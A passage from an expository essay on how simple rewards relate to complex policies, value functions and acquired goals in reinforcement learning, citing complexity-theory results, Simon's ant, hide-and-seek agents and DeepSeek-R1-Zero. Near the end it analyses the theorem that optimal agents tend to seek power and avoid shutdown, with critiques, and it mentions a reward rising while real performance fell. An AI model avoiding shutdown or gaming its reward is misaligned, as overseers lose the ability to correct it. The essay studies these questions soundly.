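3. The agent gets a reward if Arthur accepts, and nothing otherwise.

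A Turing machine changes its memory in one place at a time, so each bit of the next snapshot depends on only a few bits of the current one. The environment is therefore factored, with small tables. The maximum expected reward equals the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin plays perfectly.

Suppose that a small circuit computed a policy that earned at least 1/a(n) of the optimum. We could use it to decide whether a claim is true by putting the circuit in Merlin's place, simulating the conversation n × a(n) times with fresh coin tosses, and answering "true" if Arthur ever accepted. For a true claim, the chance that every conversation fails is at most (1 − 1/a(n))^(n·a(n)), which is less than e^−n. For a false claim, Arthur is so unlikely to accept in any one conversation that he is still unlikely to accept in any of them. This procedure would fit in a circuit of polynomial size, and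 a standard argument removes the coin tosses. Small circuits could then solve every problem in PSPACE, which contradicts the assumption.

The paper also shows that, under the same assumption, the environments can be chosen so that every small circuit does badly on a non-negligible fraction of the states, not just on a few rare ones. It then makes the stronger assumption that PSPACE is not contained in AM, the class of problems for which Arthur needs only a constant number of questions. Under that assumption, small circuits can't even get within an exponential factor of the optimal reward.

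Allender and colleagues conclude that the barrier is representational as well as computational, because good policies have no "reasonable" representation. This holds only if a reasonable representation has to be fast. A fixed program can take n, construct Mₙ, and find the best action in any state by working through all possible conversations. The optimal policy for Mₙ therefore has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about log₂ n bits plus a constant. The program needs only polynomial memory, but it can take exponential time to choose an action. The policy has a short description but a large circuit, so using it takes a lot of time or storage.

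### Satisfying a formula

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that is easier to picture, using 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "u₁ or u₂ or not u₃", and it is true when every clause contains at least one true item.

The agent sees a formula with n variables and n clauses, and first chooses whether to give up or try. If it gives up, it receives half a point at the end. If it tries, it sets the variables to 0 or 1 one after another, and receives one point if the finished assignment makes the formula true and nothing if it doesn't. Trying is the right choice exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so an agent that always chooses correctly must solve 3-SAT.

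Checking an assignment of the 100 variables only requires looking at each of the 100 clauses, but there are 2^100 assignments to choose from. Feng and Zhong prove that the reward and the transitions both belong to AC⁰, the class of functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Computing the optimal policy, however, is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest ones in it. If any of them has a polynomial-time algorithm, they all do. Feng and Zhong also show how to build a similar environment from any other NP-complete problem.

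The goal here, "make the formula true", is the same for every formula. The formulas are part of the environment, so a policy that handles all of them still has a short description, which is to try every assignment in turn.

### When the value is harder than the action

Predicting how well the agent will do can also require a lot of computation. The optimal value function gives the expected total reward from each state if the agent acts optimally from then on. Many learning algorithms estimate a version of it, the Q-function, which gives the expected total for each pair of a state and a first action.

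*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) starts with an example that amounts to a row of n lights. Each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a point whenever all the lights are off. Small circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute the reward and the transitions. Since flipping two lights never changes whether the number of lit ones is odd or even, the agent can reach the goal only if that number starts out even. Computing the value function therefore requires computing the parity of n bits, which takes a circuit of exponential size if the number of layers is fixed.

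Zhu and colleagues' main theorem covers a larger family of problems, majority MDPs. The state consists of n bits and a pointer that visits them in some order. At each step, the agent either moves the pointer forward or flips the bit it points to. Once the pointer has reached its final position and all the bits match a target pattern, the agent earns a point per step until time runs out. If m bits are wrong at the start, the best agent earns n − m + 1 points. With 7 bits, 3 of them wrong, it has 15 steps, needs 10 to reach the goal, and earns 5 points. A circuit that computes this value has to count the wrong bits, which again takes exponential size if the number of layers is fixed. They also prove a version in which flips work only under a randomly chosen condition, and the gap still appears with high probability.

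This result needs no unproved assumption, but it shows less about behavior than it may seem to. The optimal policy in the proof is the rule "flip the bit if it is wrong", which takes almost no computation. In the row of lights, the agent only has to keep switching off pairs of lit ones. An ordinary program can also compute the value function easily, by counting the wrong bits in a single pass. The value function is hard to compute only for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates. Feng and Zhong make the related criticism that a neural network with a fixed number of layers can count votes, so it can represent everything in a majority MDP, including the value function.

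Feng and Zhong construct an environment with a larger gap between the complexity of the optimal policy and that of the value function. The state contains a circuit with n gates whose values are all unknown at first. At each step the agent picks a gate, and the environment fills in its value if its inputs are already known. The goal is an output of 1. If only the final output counts, the agent can evaluate the gates in order without predicting the output. Feng and Zhong prove that the reward, the transitions and the optimal policy are all in AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. Computing the value function requires predicting the circuit's output, which is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists believe that working on many parts at once can't speed up such problems much.

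Feng and Zhong show that, when there aren't too many actions, the optimal policy is never much harder to compute than the optimal Q-function. This is because anyone who has the Q-function can find the best action by comparing its entries for the available actions. The Q-function can still be hard to compute when the policy is easy to compute.

Both papers also report experiments on simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In one task, HalfCheetah, the reward is roughly forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. Zhu and colleagues trained agents in five environments, then fitted small neural networks to the transitions, the reward and the Q-function. Their main networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, and they ran each experiment five times. In all five environments, the relative error was much larger for the Q-function than for the reward or the transitions. The pattern held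 for networks from one layer of 16 units to three layers of 64, and when they estimated the Q-function by simulation instead of taking it from the learning algorithm.

Feng and Zhong added the policy to the comparison. They used four environments, datasets of 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 samples, and five random seeds for each network. In every case, the Q-function had the largest error, the policy had the second largest, and the reward and the transitions had smaller errors than either.

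These results fit the theory, but they don't measure the size of the smallest circuit. The agents were trained and not provably optimal, and neural networks computed their policies, so a network of the same size could represent each policy exactly. The errors show how hard the functions were to learn from limited samples with a particular kind of network. That difficulty matters in practice, but a function can be hard to learn and still have a small circuit.

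### Which results depend on unproved assumptions

| Source | What is costly | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Robson, checkers on n by n boards | Deciding who can force a win | None |
| Allender and colleagues | Any policy within a polynomial factor of optimal, for small circuits | PSPACE is not contained in P/poly |
| Feng and Zhong, 3-SAT | The optimal policy, for polynomial-time programs | P ≠ NP |
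| Feng and Zhong, 3-SAT | The optimal policy, for polynomial-size neural networks with a fixed number of layers | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Feng and Zhong, circuit evaluation | The value function, for the same networks | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Zhu and colleagues | The value function, for polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers | None |

P is the class of problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. TC⁰ is AC⁰ plus gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

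In October 2026, OpenAI disproved a related conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The hypothesis can therefore no longer be used to argue that the agent facing a formula needs fully exponential time, but the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial. The factor log log n/√log n also shrinks very slowly as n grows. At 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits, it is still one half.

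A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It implies that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum over all the ways of picking one entry from each row and column of a matrix. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far. But he says it provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. The four assumptions in the table and the assumption about AM are all separations of traditional classes, so the new proof leaves them open.

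Confidence in P ≠ NP has barely changed. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he lowered his from 97 to 95 percent after the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, and raised it to 96 after VP ≠ VNP was proved. The assumption that Allender and colleagues need is safer than the claim that NP has no polynomial-size circuits, because that claim implies it.

### How common such goals are

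These theorems show that some simple goals require policies or values that are hard to compute, but not that most do. Nim has the same kind of goal as checkers. Players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can play perfectly by writing the heap sizes in binary, adding them without carrying, and moving so that the total becomes zero whenever possible, which is fast even for enormous heaps. The difference in difficulty comes from the rules of the games, since "win" is equally short in both.

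Feng and Zhong point out that their ordering fails in some environments. For example, if the transitions are complicated and the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, and the environment is harder to represent than the policy or the value. They consider such cases unusual, but their own examples are also special, since each has a known hard problem built into it.

It is largely an open question how often a simple goal's optimal policy needs a large circuit in an environment with a short description. Most functions of n bits need circuits of nearly exponential size, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But fewer than 2^m goals have descriptions shorter than m bits, so in a given environment their optimal policies could easily all be among the exceptions with small circuits. In the random environments of Harwood and colleagues, every policy is equally likely to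 be optimal, so even a simple goal nearly always needs a circuit almost as large as a full table of actions. However, those environments are themselves at least as large as the table. Zhu and colleagues ask whether a randomly sampled environment would usually combine a simple reward and simple transitions with a complicated value function, and they leave the answer to future work.

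## Where does rich behavior come from when the reward is simple?

The theorems so far mostly concern optimal policies, but animals and trained neural networks are rarely optimal. Their behavior can still be much richer than the goals they seem to have. The social scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known explanation in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*.

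### The ant and the beach

Simon describes an ant crossing a beach on its way home. It climbs a small dune at an angle, detours around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant has only a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Simon concludes that the path's complexity comes from the surface of the beach, not from the ant.

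Simon presents this as a hypothesis, which we can test by checking whether a few simple rules reproduce what the ant does. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter had already built an electromechanical "turtle" that explored its surroundings and returned to its nest to recharge. Simon asks how differently an ant-sized machine would behave from a real ant if it had rules such as "when a slope is steep, climb it at an angle". An ant's cells and molecules are very complicated, but he thinks most of that detail may not affect its path.

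Simon's hypothesis concerns trajectories. Suppose the beach is a track two lanes wide and 1,000 rows long, and a coin toss decides which lane has a pebble in each row. The ant's policy is "walk toward home in the free lane". Describing its path takes about 1,000 bits, one for each row. Without the pebbles, an ant with the same policy would walk straight ahead, and describing its path would take only about 10 bits, to give the length. The path through the pebbles looks like a record of coin flips to someone who sees nothing else, but someone with a map of the pebbles needs almost no further information to describe it, so K(path|beach) is small.

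The agent with the randomly wired buttons couldn't see the wiring, so its policy had to contain it. The ant sees each pebble just before reaching it, so its policy doesn't have to store where the pebbles are. A blind ant that had to avoid every pebble would need all 1,000 bits in advance.

Simon then makes the same claim about people, but he limits it to thinking and counts a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. A chess master, for example, remembers many positions and what to do in them. The master can be a simple system in a rich environment if those memories belong to the environment, but has a long policy if they belong to the policy. The number of bits is the same either way, so Simon's claim about people depends partly on where he draws the boundary of the agent. He puts memory outside the agent because he thinks nearly everything in human thinking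 is learned, apart from a few fixed limits.

### What a simple ant can't do

The computer scientist Eric Werner replied to this way of thinking in a 1996 paper about what ants cannot do. He argued from a principle of conservation of complexity that an agent can achieve a complex goal only if the agent or its environment matches the goal's complexity. He used the principle to examine roboticists' claims about machines that react to their surroundings without detailed plans.

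Werner (2011), in *On Programs and Genomes*, applies the principle to embryos. An organism's development can be no more complex than its genome, the cell machinery that interprets the genome, and the environment combined. This has the same form as the bound K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(E) + K(P) + c. Werner thinks that the genome must supply most of the information, because the physics of how cells interact is much the same in all mammals and so can't explain why they differ.

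Simon's and Werner's views are compatible, since Werner's principle allows the environment to supply the complexity. Simon explains how an ant comes to follow *some* complicated path, while Werner explains what it takes to produce a *particular* complicated result. Suppose the goal is to walk a specified zigzag of 1,000 patternless left and right steps across smooth sand. An ant that only knows how to head home and avoid pebbles can't do this. The 1,000 bits that specify the zigzag have to be somewhere, whether in the ant's memory, in its goal or in marks on the sand. On a beach with random pebbles, the ant can follow a complicated path without storing it, but only a path that the pebbles allow.

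The word "conservation" is slightly misleading, because the principle only sets an upper limit. Complexity can disappear, as it does when a thermostat keeps a room at a steady 20 degrees through a month of irregular weather. The limit also applies to description length, not to how complex something looks. The mathematician Ian Stewart was writing about apparent complexity when he used the phrase "conservation of complexity" in *Travels with my Ant* (1997) for a comfortable picture of nature in which simple rules imply simple behavior.

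Langton's ant, a program that Christopher Langton devised in the 1980s, is a counterexample to that view. The ant starts on an endless grid of white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then switches the square's color and steps forward. For about 10,000 steps its path looks irregular, and then it settles into a pattern that repeats every 104 steps. The grid has no obstacles, and the rules involve no randomness. The rules and the number 10,000 are a short description of the ant's first 10,000 steps, but the only obvious way to find out what those steps are is to run the program.

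This weakens one of Werner's arguments. He doubts Alan Turing's theory of how patterns form in embryos because, he argues, simple agents with simple interactions can only produce results of limited complexity. This limit does apply to K, but an organism could look extremely intricate and still have a fairly short description. Much of the human body must either be like this or owe its details to the environment and chance. The human genome has about three billion letters, or at most six billion bits, so it can't list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one.

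### How many responses a regulator needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety, which is about how many different responses a regulator needs to keep something constant.

A regulator might have the goal of keeping a dial at 0. The dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and occasional disturbances can knock it to any of them. A regulator that can turn the dial back by anything from 0 to 7 places can always restore it to 0. But if the regulator can only leave the dial alone or turn it back four places, the best it can do is leave positions 0 to 3 alone and turn positions 4 to 7 back, so the dial can still end up in any of four positions. Measured in bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3, the responses have a variety of 1, and a variety of 2 remains in the outcome.

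In general, if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − B,

where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities and B is any reduction that happens without the regulator. If the dial can only rest on even numbers, so that it slips from 1 to 0, from 3 to 2 and so on, then B is 1 bit. The regulator with two responses now leaves the dial at either 0 or 2, which is a variety of 1 bit.

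Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns against a popular version of the law that leaves out B and requires at least as many responses as disturbances. Its counterexample is a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons. The bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements, yet it copes with a complex environment. Moving at random is usually enough to take it somewhere better.

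Ashby's law explains why a simple goal often requires varied behavior. The goal "keep the dial at 0" fits on one line, but the regulator must be able to respond differently to each disturbance. Its policy can still be simple, because "turn the dial back as far as it moved" works for any number of positions.

*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) mentions a stronger law, which replaces variety with complexity and requires an efficient active controller to be at least as complex as what it controls. This law is too strong if complexity means K. A record of a million random knocks to the dial has a complexity of about three million bits, but the one-line rule handles every knock.

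*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalize to multi-step tasks with different goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's policy. The agent needs a more accurate model to perform better or achieve more complex goals. This is close to Werner's claim, except that the information about the environment must be inside the agent. The theorem applies to agents with a range of goals, so it doesn't cover an ant whose only goal is to return home.

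### Hide-and-seek

Pebbles don't react to the ant, but in many environments the obstacles include other agents that are also learning. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a well-known OpenAI experiment that shows how much this can add to the complexity of behavior. The researchers trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three, in an area with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move around, grab objects and lock them in place.

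Each game lasted 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. The only other part of the reward was a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area. Agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. Even so, six strategies appeared one after another:

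| Games played so far | New behavior |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
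| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Seekers can ride boxes because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. When a seeker stands on a box, grips it, and moves, the box moves too.

These strategies depended on features of the environment, including the quirk that makes box riding possible. The walls, the boxes and the number of players also changed from game to game, and when Baker and colleagues reduced this randomness, fewer of the six stages appeared. In some of those runs, the hiders only learned to run away and use boxes as movable shields.

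The opponents supplied a series of new problems. Locking ramps is pointless until seekers use them, and seekers have no use for ramps until hiders build shelters. If the seekers had never improved, the hiders could have stopped at the first strategy that worked. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. These agents moved the boxes often when novelty depended only on where the boxes were, but much less when it depended on everything the agents could observe. The comparison shows that a general push to explore was not enough, but it doesn't isolate what opponents add, because the reward changed as well.

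The learning opponents directed the search, but they did not add information from outside. As with Yudkowsky's simulated organisms, the final policies can't have a much longer description than the program that produced them, including its random numbers, even though the default network had 1.6 million adjustable parameters. The search took about 132 million games and 34 hours on a large computing system to get as far as locking the ramps.

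### When opponents make behavior more complex

Competition doesn't always make agents more complex. In one early simulation of evolving computer programs, parasites evolved that were shorter because they used their neighbors' copying instructions. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) describes a model, Foodchain, that avoids this outcome. Each organism has a string of letters for attack and another for defense, and a predator eats its prey unless the prey's defense matches the attack. An attack one letter longer than the defense always succeeds, so any defense can be beaten by a longer attack. Hide-and-seek doesn't guarantee that every strategy can be beaten, and Baker and colleagues think that their agents probably wouldn't get beyond the sixth strategy without a richer environment.

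Researchers have also tried to measure the complexity of an evolved agent directly. In one simulation, a prey had to escape from a predator that had several advantages. The prey was controlled by a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, and a genetic algorithm improved the network by selection and mutation. As the predator became more skilled, the prey had to develop more complex strategies. The researchers estimated the prey's algorithmic complexity and concluded that complexity is necessary for non-trivial tasks. They ran another experiment to distinguish chaotic behavior, which simple rules can generate, from random behavior.

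In this study, the predator's growing skill put pressure on the prey, and selection produced their responses. But compression measurements can't support the conclusion that the prey had to be complex. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and as Olifer points out, the length of a compressed file overestimates it, so a high estimate can't show that no simpler prey would have escaped. At most, the experiments show that the prey that evolved looked more complex as their task became harder.

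Random behavior can also be useful against an opponent. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) analyzes an experiment in which a rat chose between two holes while a computer program tried to predict its choice. The rat received a reward only if the program guessed wrong. The program had three versions, each more sophisticated than the last. When rats faced a version they couldn't outsmart, they stopped trying to predict it and began to choose at random.

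If a rat plays against a program that can detect any pattern in its choices, the rat's best policy is to choose between the two options at random, with equal probability, each time. The program makes it worthwhile to be unpredictable, and noise in the rat's choices makes the record of them complex.

### Rewarding a language model for correct answers

Hide-and-seek agents start from random weights, whereas large language models already contain a great deal of information before they receive any reward. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to write out long chains of reasoning even though its reward did not depend on how it reasoned. Its training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion words or pieces of words, called tokens (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*,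 2025).

They then trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic in the following way:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. A program scores each answer. One part of the score is for a correct result, which the program checks against a known answer or by running test cases. The other part, with equal weight, is for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
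3. The learning algorithm compares each score with the average of the 16. It makes answers with above-average scores more likely and answers with below-average scores less likely.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. When it answered each question several times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7 percent. On the hardest of five difficulty levels in another collection of problems, its accuracy rose from about 55 to about 90 percent.

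The model's answers also became much longer and contained more signs of checking. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and these words became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. The word counts are only a rough measure of reflection, and some of the increase may be due to longer answers.

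Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in answer length to the model's own adaptation. But at step 8,200 they raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that both length and performance jumped at that point. So at least one of the most visible changes during training followed a decision by the designers.

The three steps above also show why the starting model matters. If all 16 answers are wrong in the same way, they get the same score, and the algorithm can't learn anything from comparing them. A model that solves a question one time in ten will have at least one success in 81 percent of groups of 16. A model that solves it one time in a million will have a success in only about one group in 62,500. A network with random weights would practically never write a correct solution, so there would be nothing to reinforce.

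DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that its training data contained a significant amount of written reasoning, which let it generate plausible candidates, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages in the data also contained answers from OpenAI's models. Not all the inherited habits were useful. The pretraining data were mostly in Chinese and English, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed the two languages while reasoning, although nothing in the reward encouraged this.

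By a rough count, the reward itself could add little information. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If both checks are pass or fail, each answer gets at most two bits of feedback, for a total of about 10.6 million bits, or 1.3 megabytes. These bits are enough to reconstruct the final model, given the starting model, the questions, the training program and the random numbers it used. The starting model's parameters, by comparison, take up hundreds of gigabytes.

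The reward is also less simple than it looks. "Be correct and use the right format" is a short phrase, but computing the reward requires the answers to the questions, so a full description of the reward function includes the answer key or a way to work out the answers.

Experiments with other models support the view that pretraining supplied much of the richness, although they don't show which part of pretraining was needed. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried the same kind of training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method needs a sufficiently large model.

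Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model of about the same size, did improve. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for a version that its makers had trained to follow instructions. Qwen2-Math-7B had learned from human mathematics, but it can't have copied its long reasoning from the output of reasoning models, because it came out in August 2024, before OpenAI released the first one.

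DeepSeek also compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought its score on AIME 2024 to 47.0 percent. Training it instead to imitate about 800,000 examples made with the larger DeepSeek-R1 brought the score to 72.6 percent, without any reinforcement learning. The examples taught it methods that reinforcement learning had not found. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, then, most of the components of its behavior came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning selected and combined them into behavior that the starting model rarely produced.

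### Why the training reward need not be the acquired goal

During training, an outside program calculates the reward, and the learning algorithm uses that number to adjust the network's weights. After training, the network can run without anyone calculating the reward. It keeps the adjustments, which don't have to include any representation of the reward. If we model the trained network as pursuing a goal, the reward function is one of many candidates for that goal.

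The candidate goals can be hard to distinguish because in most training games they lead to the same actions and earn the same points. A hider that builds shelters, for example, might be pursuing "stay out of sight", "get behind locked boxes" or "keep the seekers away from me". If the boxes were made of glass, a hider with the second goal would still sit inside its shelter in plain view, but one with the first goal wouldn't. The reward doesn't determine what the network does in situations that never come up in training, because its behavior there doesn't affect its score. That behavior depends on the starting weights, the learning algorithm and the games that the network happened to play.

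The reward can also differ from what the designers wanted. DeepSeek used a second neural network to score how helpful answers were to general questions, which have no answer key. In one training run with this score, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. A reward that perfectly measured what DeepSeek wanted would remove this problem, but the trained system could still acquire a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

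Natural selection is an older example of the difference. It has a simple criterion, leaving as many surviving descendants as possible. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* measures a genome's complexity by how much information it contains about the environment in which it evolved. It shows that this amount always increases in a fixed environment if an organism's fitness depends only on its own genetic sequence. The information comes from the environment, and selection transfers it to the genome. If the environment changes, some genes no longer carry information about it, and the complexity can fall.

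Yet few animals, if any, have the goal of leaving descendants. People want food, warmth, sleep, company and sex, and many of them use contraception. Our ancestors' liking for sweet things helped them survive because sweet foods were rich in energy, and people today still like the sweetness of calorie-free sweeteners. In the ancestral environment, foods that tasted sweet usually also helped people reproduce, so there was little selection pressure to care about reproduction itself.

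The goals that people acquired in this way take much longer to describe than the criterion that selected them. This is possible for the same reason that a policy can be more complex than a goal. A trained system's goal is one of the products of its training, so if a short program could read the goal off the trained system, then

K(acquired goal) ≤ K(reward) + K(training environment) + K(learning procedure) + c,

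where the learning procedure includes any random numbers and any earlier training. The last two terms can be very large. A one-line reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the system it produces has a one-line goal, just as it doesn't guarantee simple behavior.

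## When does a complex goal produce simple behavior?

The bound K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(E) + K(P) + c limits how complex a policy can be, but it allows the policy to be much simpler than the goal. For example, if we multiply the reward for "reach cell x" by a patternless number with a million digits, the goal takes about three million bits to write down, but the agent still walks to cell x as before.

### More goals than policies

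Suppose a goal on the 10 by 10 grid assigns a reward from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits, to each of the 400 combinations of a cell and a move. A complete reward table then has 3,200 bits, so there are 2^3200 possible goals. There are only 2^200 deterministic policies, so a policy can contain at most 200 bits of information about the goal. On average, 2^3000 goals lead to each policy, and they can't be told apart even from the whole policy.

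If we fill in the table at random, the goal almost certainly has no description much shorter than 3,200 bits. The policy fits in a 200-bit table, so a random goal is nearly always far more complex than the behavior it leads to. It is also far from the simplest goal that fits the behavior, since the reward function R_π, which gives a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does, can be described in only 200 bits.

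The behavior may look complex, though. An agent that cares only about its next reward picks the largest of four random numbers in each cell. Two moves tie for the largest in fewer than one cell in a hundred, so all 2^200 policies are almost equally likely, and the agent's moves are about as irregular as moves on this grid can be. A patient agent's moves are more regular, because from every cell it heads for the loop of moves that gives the most reward in the long run.

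### Goals that share their first steps

Very different goals often require the same preparations. Money, for example, helps with most projects. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a theorem about this and illustrate it with a small graph. An agent in a hallway has three possible first moves, and it can't return from any of them:

| First move | What the agent can do afterward |
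|---|---|
| Shut down | Stay shut down |
| Go left | Stay at A, or alternate between A and B |
| Go right | Stay at C, stay at D, or alternate between them |

A reward function gives each state a number. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the left room's rewards with the right room's (A with C and B with D) makes going right better, because the agent can now earn on the right whatever it could have earned on the left. Each reward function that favors left therefore has a different partner that favors right. But swapping the rewards of a function that favors right doesn't always produce one that favors left, because the agent can stay at both C and D but can't stay at B.

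For example, suppose A, B, C, D and the shutdown state have rewards of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 45 in some order, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Going right is the best first move in 60 of the 120 possible orders, going left in 30, and shutting down in 30.

Suppose the futures that one action makes possible include a relabeled copy of the futures that a second action makes possible, and the agent can reach the states in those futures only by taking one of the two actions now. Then for any reward function and any discount factor, at least as many of the function's permutations (ways of assigning the same rewards to different states) make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. For agents that maximize their long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues prove a related result that needs less symmetry. They conclude that most permutations make it optimal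 to avoid shutdown when there are several other states to settle in. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

The "power" in the title is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it by averaging the best achievable score over many reward functions. They leave out the reward for the current state and rescale the score so that it doesn't grow with the agent's patience. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one draw. At C or D it is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. At A it is about 7/12 for a very patient agent, because the agent can visit B only every other step.

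So many goals lead to the same first move that an observer learns little about the goal from that move, and much more from where the agent settles. Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on and settle in any of 1,000 other states. If all the rewards differ and every assignment of rewards to states is equally likely, a patient agent shuts down in one case out of 1,001. On average, the choice of whether to carry on provides about 0.01 bits of information, while the choice of where to settle provides about 10 bits.

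An old computer chess experiment by Beal and Smith shows a similar effect. They replaced a chess program's usual method of judging positions with a random number generator and had it look several moves ahead. Versions that looked further ahead consistently beat versions that didn't. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain an extremely high number, so the program tended to choose moves that left it with many legal moves later. This mobility is a real advantage in chess.

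### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see exactly which state it is in. The environment must also have the right symmetry, which irregular randomness can destroy. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the approach to agents that are not optimal, including ones that learn.

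The form of the goal matters too. Suppose a goal can give a separate score to every complete history of actions and observations. In a deterministic environment, each first move then leads to equally many histories, because different sequences of actions count as different histories even when the actions have no effect. If such a goal is chosen at random, no first move is more likely than another to be best, and the best behavior looks like random twitching.

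The main criticism concerns the word "most". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn very little about how an agent will behave from permutations of its values, because it acts on the values it has. He gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers makes robbery the better choice, but it doesn't follow that the man could easily have had those values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, a crime is the best choice under most permutations, yet he is hardly more likely to become a criminal.

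Thorstad also changes the graph by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favor going there. If we accept this, designers could make a dangerous agent harmless by offering it a Dreamland. If we object that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, we are no longer treating all permutations alike, as the argument that agents avoid shutdown requires.

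The theorem still holds despite this criticism, but the count depends on how finely we divide the world into states. To turn the count into a probability, we also need to know how likely each goal is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. If shorter goals are more likely, as under the Solomonoff prior, the count could change a great deal, because a permutation of a short goal may take many more bits to describe.

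*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that power is useful for many goals, but points out that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. In those situations, knowing that agents tend to pursue power doesn't help predict what the agent will do. It helps more when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Agents with limited capacity

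Even when a goal calls for a different action in every situation, an agent may be unable to take every situation into account. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, treat a policy as a communication channel that carries information from the state to the action. They measure a policy's complexity by the mutual information between the two:

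I(S; A) = Σ P(s) π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / P(a)]

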